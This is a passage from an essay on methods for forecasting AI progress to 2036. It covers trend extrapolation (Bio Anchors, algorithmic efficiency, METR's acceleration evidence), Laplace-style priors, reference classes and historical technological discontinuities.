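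Cotra's 30% rested on a measured trend. In a 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown calculated how much computation six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on something as broad as transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate was instead too low, because efficiency improved much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier. Matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already made most of the available gains. Without Cotra's adjustment, the forecast for ten years of algorithmic progress would have been about 180-fold, still too low by a factor of more than 300.

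Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her forecast was still too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Alexander's contemporaries now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a likely reason, which is that Cotra had entered quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values, so the forecast did not reflect uncertainty about them.

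The judgement "twenty years too late" is provisional, because nobody can yet compare the report with what happened. Alexander compares it with what forecasters believed in early 2026. He also discusses human-level AI, whereas Cotra's definition requires the whole economy to grow by at least 20% a year, which might happen much later. Someone who uses that definition could still defend a median in the 2040s.

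### What counts as algorithmic progress

The 200% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that these similar estimates measure different things. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a model, while Epoch's figure is about training one.

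According to the essay, improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer design that nearly all language models use, add up to less than a tenfold gain. That is about 30% a year, which matches Cotra's figure. The rest of the gains came from better training data, software fitted more closely to the chips, and new kinds of training that are hard to express as efficiency. So Cotra may have been roughly right about learning methods, narrowly defined, but the model needed a broader quantity that covered every way of getting more capability from the same number of operations.

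The essay checks this account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough breakdown of the drop is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from software optimisation and 8-fold from data. Everything except hardware comes to 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, while learning methods alone come to about 1.26-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models. But it shows that forecasters can get very different rates from the same history, depending on what they count as algorithmic progress.

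One objection to Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress is that some inventions help large models more than small ones. This matters even more for a ten-year forecast. If the Transformer was ten times more of an improvement at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, Epoch's method would record a tenfold gain over those years even with no new inventions. Such gains come from scaling up and would stop if the scaling stopped. A forecasting model that multiplies computation by algorithmic progress does not account for this, because it treats the two as separate.

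### Could the model have given any date?

Critics say the more basic problem with Bio Anchors, beyond one bad number, was that it had so many adjustable inputs that users could reach very different dates with reasonable-looking values. One forecaster changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a more plausible value and got a median of about 2030. If the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs, the date comes from that person's judgement, and the biology adds little.

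Averaging the anchors doesn't remove this problem. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours to days, hardly changes the result. A critic could still object that if a method also produces an anchor based on the nervous systems of worms, there is reason to doubt its other anchors. Errors cancel only when they are independent. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the typical combined error is a factor of about 4.7. If all five are wrong in the same direction, it is a factor of 32. Alexander finds that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction.

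The best reply is that people can measure some of the inputs. Crox did not choose growth rates to suit a preferred date, and using measured rates moved the result to 2030. Forecasters therefore learned from the model what to measure, even though its first answer was poor. This reply works for growth rates but not for the anchors, which nobody can check until transformative AI exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected this approach in 2021 because he did not believe that the brain's computation indicates how much an artificial system needs. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built a working aeroplane in 1900 by putting more resources into existing methods, but by 1920 aeroplanes were common. He also argued that if existing AI methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones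 first. He therefore expected AI before the 2050s whether or not deep learning, the training of large neural networks, turned out to be enough.

Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right about the date but that no new paradigm has appeared. The main candidate for one is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and use extra computation on each answer. Alexander thinks they are too small a change to explain Cotra's error. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders disagree, because reasoning models gave developers a second way to turn computation into ability, which Cotra's model did not include. The measured rates account for most of the error, which supports Alexander's view, although reasoning models would count as algorithmic progress under a broad enough definition.

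Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, offers a more modest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms and values the method for the limits it sets. It gave good reason to doubt forecasts of a century or more, but the 10% probability it gave for 2031 now looks much too low.

### Where on the line does an ability appear?

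Cotra needed the anchors because a trend doesn't show at what level particular abilities begin. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height.

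One example is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity falls smoothly as developers add computation, so they can predict it well. But nobody could have predicted from it how well a model would play chess, which developers can only learn by training the model and testing it.

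Measuring task length in hours of human work doesn't avoid this problem. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee, even with a task length of about a working week. The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty in forecasting an automated coder, which it defines as an AI that a company would sooner fire its software engineers than give up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had used judgement to cut the required length from three years to one.

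When a trend is steep, however, even a large disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date only moderately. Cutting the required task length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if task length doubles every four months. Suppose one forecaster thinks an automated coder needs a task length of a working month, and another thinks it needs a thousand times that. Their thresholds are ten doublings apart, so their dates differ by a little over three years, and both would expect automated coders well before 2036.

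This defence fails if no point on the trend line corresponds to the ability. A system could complete ever longer software tasks and still be poor at deciding which software is worth writing. A forecaster can reduce this risk by extrapolating something closer to the ability in question. Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help. If uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, uplift minus one would have doubled from 0.5 to 1, and another doubling over the next six months would bring uplift to 3. They still have to decide how much uplift makes engineers dispensable, but they can at least ask engineers how much AI is helping them.

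### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil argues against extrapolating to new tasks by citing earlier forecasts that inferred AI's next abilities from its current ones. In a well-known 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne reasoned that a programmer must be able to write down rules for every situation a computer will face. That was true of most software at the time, but neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Later in the decade, the most successful systems classified images and predicted outcomes from labelled examples, and some economists described AI as a technology for making prediction cheap. That description soon looked narrow too, as newer systems could write and draw.

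Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In that estimate, roughly 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to language models, and companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, and Erdil's rough version of the calculation gives a gain of 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better language model. But the estimate leaves out every task that AI could not do in 2024 and will be able to do by 2034, and Erdil expects those tasks to provide most of the economic gains.

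For such tasks Erdil would start from the human brain. It performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a human education takes about 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Erdil concludes that what AI still lacks is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. AI should therefore catch up first on tasks where it has plenty of data and the brain's algorithm is not especially good. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but hardly any time to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected science to be more exposed to automation than economists thought. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis twenty months later fits that expectation.

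Cotra's Bio Anchors report complicates the advice to prefer reasoning like Erdil's. His method is similar to the report's, and it takes its upper limit from evolution, as one of Cotra's anchors did. The brain-based part of Cotra's report has held up better than the extrapolated part, which supports Erdil. But researchers can measure rates of progress every year and can't measure how much computation human-level AI will need, so the two parts have faced very different tests.

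Extrapolation is also less vulnerable to Erdil's objection when the forecaster extends a scale of underlying capability. A score on a single test stays near zero for years and then rises sharply, so a straight line through the early scores misses the rise. When capability grows steadily on Epoch's scale, scores on each test rise suddenly as the best models reach that test's difficulty. A forecaster who knows a test's difficulty can predict that rise years ahead.

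Predicting when AI will pass a test requires an estimate of the test's difficulty. If every model scores zero, the data show only that the test is much harder than present AI can manage, not whether AI will pass it in three years or thirty. Extrapolation can therefore support the claim that AI in 2036 will do many things it can't do now, but it can't identify most of them.

### When AI speeds up AI research

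Growth rates can also change. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added to Cotra's model the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, this feedback had barely begun. By November its effect was probably large, if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

The evidence that METR could publish is mixed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster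 than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling in overall progress would imply a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (The measured rates in the table above give 3.1.) Algorithmic discoveries require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which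 raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The AI Futures Project built its forecasts around this kind of feedback and was still surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI so capable that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the best human researchers without AI.

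They reach that date by comparing several methods. Simple extrapolations, which assume no further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their feedback model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves less weight because those runs come from the far tail of a model that had just failed, for reasons its makers have not yet worked out. The simple extrapolations are more persuasive because they reach similar dates without assuming any feedback, though they still depend on METR's estimate and on what staff say about their own productivity.

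OpenAI's figures show faster progress on some research tasks and weak performance on others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

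The uneven results are the best defence of extrapolation against the feedback argument. If AI makes half of all research work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, research becomes only 1.8 times faster overall. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. Apparent accelerations can also have ordinary causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several possible causes of an earlier jump by Anthropic's Mythos model, including chance, catching up after a weak period, and an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating.

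Whether the acceleration lasts matters far more to a ten-year forecast than its exact size. If progress runs at double speed for one year and then returns to normal, the decade brings eleven years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it stays at double speed, the decade brings twenty. If the speed keeps doubling every year, the decade brings about two thousand, and the old trend no longer helps with the forecast. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, but METR's evidence makes it hard to justify a forecast for 2036 that gives no weight to the faster cases.

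### When money, chips, power or data run short

Cost is the main pressure in the other direction. In Crox's comparison, the physical computation used for training grew 3.6-fold a year. Hardware improves by about 30% a year, so the remaining 2.8-fold came from higher spending and longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that takes years to train will be out of date when it is finished. If spending alone had to supply the 2.8-fold yearly growth, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $27 trillion in ten years, close to the annual output of the United States.

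Chips and power may run short sooner than money, because factories and power stations take years to build. The largest training run also can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips for long. A shortage of good data would show up as slower algorithmic progress, because most estimates of that progress include gains from better data. In the nanochat example, leaving out those gains cuts the annual gain from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

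Some recent growth also came from a source that developers can use only once. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth in task length since 2024 to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than total compute. If its share rises from 1% to 50%, it grows fifty times more than the total, but after that it can grow only slightly faster than the total. The essay therefore forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's data showed little sign of one by October 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

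The measured rates give a rough idea of how severe a slowdown might be. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, but algorithms still improved threefold a year and hardware by 30%, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 57% of the present pace. If algorithmic progress also fell to 30% a year, because most of it had depended on scaling or new data, the pace would fall to 22% of the present one.

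Even then, extrapolation is less wrong than it might seem, because the limits would not take effect immediately. If the present pace lasts four more years and one of these slowdowns begins at the end of 2030, effective compute would still achieve 53% to 75% of the growth that the trend implies by 2036, measured on a logarithmic scale. On Cotra's original assumptions, the figure would be 54%. So if spending suddenly and permanently stopped growing four years from now, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would be off by about as much as Cotra was in the other direction, and probably by less.

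## How do past episodes become a probability?

Extrapolation needs a series of measurements, and for some of the most important questions about AI, none exists. For example, no AI has yet taken over a human researcher's whole job, so forecasters have no trend to extend to the year when one will. They can still estimate a probability from the past, either by counting the years in which the event didn't happen or by collecting similar earlier cases.

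### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to count failures comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the last n days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, it was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

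For an event that has not happened in n years, the same formula gives the chance of another year without it. The chance of ten more such years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + 10)/(n + 11) = (n + 1)/(n + 11),

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance that the event happens within ten years is therefore 10/(n + 11).

Take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, and seventy years without AGI give a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that it arrives by the end of 2036. But a forecaster could also start counting in 2012, the year of AlexNet, arguing that earlier researchers lacked the computers and methods to succeed, so their failures are weak evidence. That leaves fourteen years of failure and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. The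 two forecasts use the same rule and the same facts about AI, but the later starting year more than triples the probability.

The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. A forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly ones. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, suggest a correction that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If an event has not happened in n years of observation, the corrected chance that it happens in the next ten is 10/(n + 10). The correction hardly changes the figures for 2036, though, and the forecaster still has to choose a starting date.

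### Davidson's starting probabilities

A 50% chance of success in the first year is far too high for an ambitious research project. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) keeps Laplace's method but replaces that assumption. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much work and computation went into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

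The calculation needs four inputs: a starting date, a definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N and the fourth input is v, then after n failures the next trial has a probability of

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Someone who starts at 1/100 and sees fifty failures would move to 1/150 if v is 1, but to 1/600 if v is 0.1. The move to 1/600 looks like an overreaction, since fifty straight failures are more likely than not when each trial has a 1% chance of success.

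With yearly trials and v set to 1, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/(N + n + 9). Davidson's central value for the first-year probability is 1/300, which gives 2.6% for the ten years after 2026 if we count from 1956, and 3.1% if we count from 2012. The result now depends almost entirely on the 1/300 and hardly at all on the starting date, because seventy failures are weak evidence about something that had only a 1-in-300 chance each year.

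Davidson takes that figure from four reference classes. The table shows what each implies for the ten years after 2026, again counting from 1956.

| Reference class | First-year probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 4.8% |
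| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

The first class rests on eleven successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson considers it the most relevant, but lowers the cautious estimate because the list contains only successes. The second assumes that history has seen two developments on the scale of AGI. The third is a consistency check. If the same method, applied to every ambitious project of 2020, predicted several technological revolutions a decade, its probabilities would be too high. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. Their rate describes mathematicians working without AI, and it may no longer hold because Williams reported that a mathematician has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

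Davidson calls all four arguments weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction gives a ten-year chance of between about 1% and 6%.

The probability also depends on what counts as a trial. Because the effort put into AI varies so much from year to year, Davidson tries alternatives to the calendar year, defining a trial as a 1% increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computation used for the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions give many trials before 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation.

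The computation version already needs a faster growth rate than Davidson's lower projection assumed. That projection had the largest training run of 2036 costing $100 million, on hardware a hundred times cheaper per operation than in 2020. Such a run would use about 2,200 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Crox measured, developers would have reached that level in 2026, ten years early. If that growth continued until 2036, Davidson's central inputs would give roughly a 10% chance of AGI over the next ten years, about four times the chance from the version that counts calendar years.

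Davidson combines the versions by giving each a weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifts the weights towards the versions under which the failures up to 2020 were more likely. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4.6%.

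In Davidson's framework, decades of failed attempts to build AGI can rule out great confidence that it is close, but they can't push the probability much below 5%. This result holds under most changes to the inputs. To justify a lower probability, people who sometimes argue from these failures that AGI must be far off would need to have believed, before the research began, that it would probably take centuries.

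The person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do, so 4.6%, or odds of about 1 to 21, is only a starting point. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The growth in task length and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic might together be that strong, though nobody has a sound way to measure it. Karnofsky used Davidson's results this way in 2021 to judge how strong a detailed argument for early AGI would have to be. He put the chance of AGI by 2060 at about 50%, against Davidson's 13%. Closing that gap takes evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't, and Karnofsky thought the gap was small enough for ordinary evidence to close.

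The method lacks a test like Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Davidson suggests applying his framework to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but lists this as future work.

### Structured analogies

Forecasters often know of a few earlier episodes that each resemble the new one in some way but don't form a class whose outcomes they could count. Most people then pick the episode that supports what they already think and stop looking. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure meant to prevent this.

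An administrator writes a short description of the situation, lists the possible outcomes, and recruits experts. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and marks which outcome it matches. The administrator then makes a forecast from each expert's answers by taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where experts might recognise them. They included artists occupying a gallery to demand state support, a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company, and two countries with troops at their border in a dispute over a dam. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, and guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and the structured procedure was right 46% of the time. The procedure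 did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, although in one of those, the takeover, it was right only once in twelve attempts. The exception was a nurses' pay dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and the procedure 57%.

Forecasts were 38% accurate when experts could think of only one analogy and 56% accurate when they thought of two or more. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had two or more and also had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, and discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference.

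In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. They were right a quarter of the time, while the mechanical rule applied to the same analogies was right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies instead of using only the closest, and each was less accurate, at 39% or 40%. So the advantage of having several analogies probably didn't come from averaging them. An expert with three analogies may be able to choose a better one, or experts who can recall several similar cases may know more about the problem, in which case making someone else list three would achieve less.

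Applying this procedure to AI in 2036 is harder than applying it to a pay dispute. An expert might name the spread of electricity, the growth of the internet, and the years since AlexNet, and rate how similar each is. But the procedure requires a list of outcomes that the old cases and the new one share, and nobody has direct experience of a technology that does research on itself. The evidence for it also comes from only eight conflicts. The easiest part to apply to AI is writing down several precedents and their differences from the present before making any forecast.

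### Choosing the class

Davidson's table and the experts' ratings both depend on judging which cases are similar, and any case is similar to many others. The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in 1876 with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of living to 61 depends on whether we count him among Englishmen of fifty or among people with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

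An insurer with millions of records can estimate a person's chance of survival from people who share nearly every feature that affects it. A forecaster of AI can't do the same with past technologies, because a fair number are loosely similar to AI, but each added requirement shortens the list until almost none are left. Few technologies have transformed most kinds of work, fewer still improved as quickly as AI, and none had begun to speed up its own development in the way AI has.

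There is good evidence for looking at past cases first. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that was designing a school course in decision-making and expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced colleague, who had made one of those estimates, how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames such errors on the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to add reference class forecasting to their usual methods.

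Planning in detail can make a forecast less accurate. In one experiment, people who described exactly where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepts these findings but denies that they support outside views of AI. A student's next essay resembles the last ten about as closely as those resemble one another, so the last ten are a good basis for predicting it. He argues that a self-improving AI differs far more from every proposed precedent. People then trade rival classes, which he calls "reference class tennis", and whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it belonged to their class. One writer had put self-improving AI among predictions of a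 new world, which supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put it among rare jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and inferred that after the next one the economy might double every week or two. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the start of deliberate human design, a class that suggests nearly any forecast based on continuity will be too timid.

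Hanson replied that he had never offered his growth series as a reason to stop arguing, and that he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He saw the difference between outside and inside views as one of degree. Outside views rely on features that are easy to observe and have proved useful before, while inside views rely on longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how useful concepts such as "self-improving" had been to earlier forecasters. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle which easily observed features to use, which is what they disagreed about.

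Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts, has a different complaint, that people use "outside view" for too many methods. The uses he collected from conversation included reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of several models, deference to experts, corrections for a suspected bias, and reluctance to believe anything that sounds like science fiction. Some people called Cotra's biological anchors model an outside view and others called it an inside view. The experiments on shopping and essays support only the use of reference classes, yet the other methods gain credibility from sharing the name. Kokotajlo proposes dropping both terms and naming the method. One objection is that most people already make clear which method they mean, and that intellectuals in general still pay too little attention to past cases.

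The critics have the stronger argument about the evidence on AI, because nobody has shown that choosing a reference class for a unique technology works better than reasoning about its causes. The bias that Kahneman found may not apply, since his colleagues were predicting their own work and Cotra's errors about AI went in the opposite direction. But no experiment has shown that setting aside all past cases works better either. Davidson uses several classes and states the weight on each, which at least lets readers see how much the answer depends on the choice of class.

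### Which history is the model?

A forecaster who avoids reference classes still needs some idea of how technology usually develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that differences in such ideas explain much of the disagreement about AI. They distinguish transformationalists, who think AGI will come and change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt it. They say the two camps disagree on three questions that knowledge of current AI can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what shape technological progress takes.

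Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose data on the history of complexity Kurzweil used, have argued for years about the shape of progress. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. Kurzweil holds that each technology gives rise to a steeper successor, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks the whole is itself an S-curve and that we are somewhere near the middle. Both views could fit the same historical record and differ only in what they predict will follow.

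The view that progress accelerates and the view that it levels off have both produced bad forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams assumed that human thought would grow the way coal mining had, and expected its progress to become almost vertical by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

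Sceptics can also point to more recent history from economics. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, because ideas get harder to find. Fisher and Severini use this to describe three possible futures. Progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster than innovations, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations outpace obstacles, with each innovation making the next easier. METR's evidence from Anthropic is directly relevant to which of these futures AI is in, so the question is less purely philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest.

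They also argue that transformationalists have more to prove, because they must defend an answer to all three questions. That is true of the claim that AGI will inevitably transform society. A forecast of which tasks AI will do in 2036 needs much less support, because it doesn't depend on whether the system is intelligent in the philosopher's sense, and progress has to continue for only ten years.

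The choice between an exponential and an S-curve matters over ten years because AI is improving so fast. Suppose task length has a ceiling a thousand times above its present level. AI would reach it in about three years at tenfold growth a year, and in a little over six at threefold growth. Solar modules, whose price falls by 10% a year, would take about seventy years to become a thousand times cheaper, so a forecaster of solar prices doesn't need to settle the argument between Kurzweil and Modis to look ten years ahead.

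## What happens when precedents are chosen for convenience?

Exponentials and S-curves are smooth, but some technologies have jumped far ahead of their trend in a single step, as explosives did with the atomic bomb in 1945. A forecaster can estimate how likely AI is to do the same by 2036 from how often it has happened before, but the estimate depends heavily on where the list of technologies comes from. One count of such jumps, or discontinuities, found a very large one in 32% of the trends it covered, while another produced figures as low as 8%.

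### Looking for jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group, which studies the future of AI, searched for jumps in progress from about 2015 to 2019. Its staff asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their own website, and looked through Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. This gave them about ninety suggestions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. They then looked for something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and gathered historical figures for it. They left out many suggestions because they found no usable data.

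AI Impacts measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years and moderate if ten to a hundred. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. When earlier records are few or scattered, a new one that departs from the trend is not very surprising.

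AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) gives results for 38 trends. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and just ten events produced all of these jumps. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 put the speed of short messages more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Another was the atomic bomb. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, while early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

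Other famous inventions were less abrupt. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition accuracy up to AlexNet, jumped ahead by as much as ten years' progress.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, here in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years early.

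AI Impacts warned that its sample was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, because its staff had set out to find them. It therefore offered the 32% only as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. The figure may not even be an upper bound, because the staff followed some trends for short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. The trends also overlap. The pyramid of Djoser, built in about 2650 BC, counts as a jump in three trends for the height of structures. Three more of the twelve trends concern how fast people, messages or weapons can cross the Atlantic.

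### A list that someone made for another purpose

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, recorded judgements about technologies that nobody had picked for their sudden jumps in progress. He took fifty of them from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, which runs from candle making and condoms to aviation and robotics. Its editors had no particular reason to favour technologies that advanced suddenly.

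For most of the 50 technologies, he read the Wikipedia article and decided whether there had plausibly been a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated the jump as big for 12 technologies (24%). He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test of being large and robust, which leaves 4 technologies (8%).

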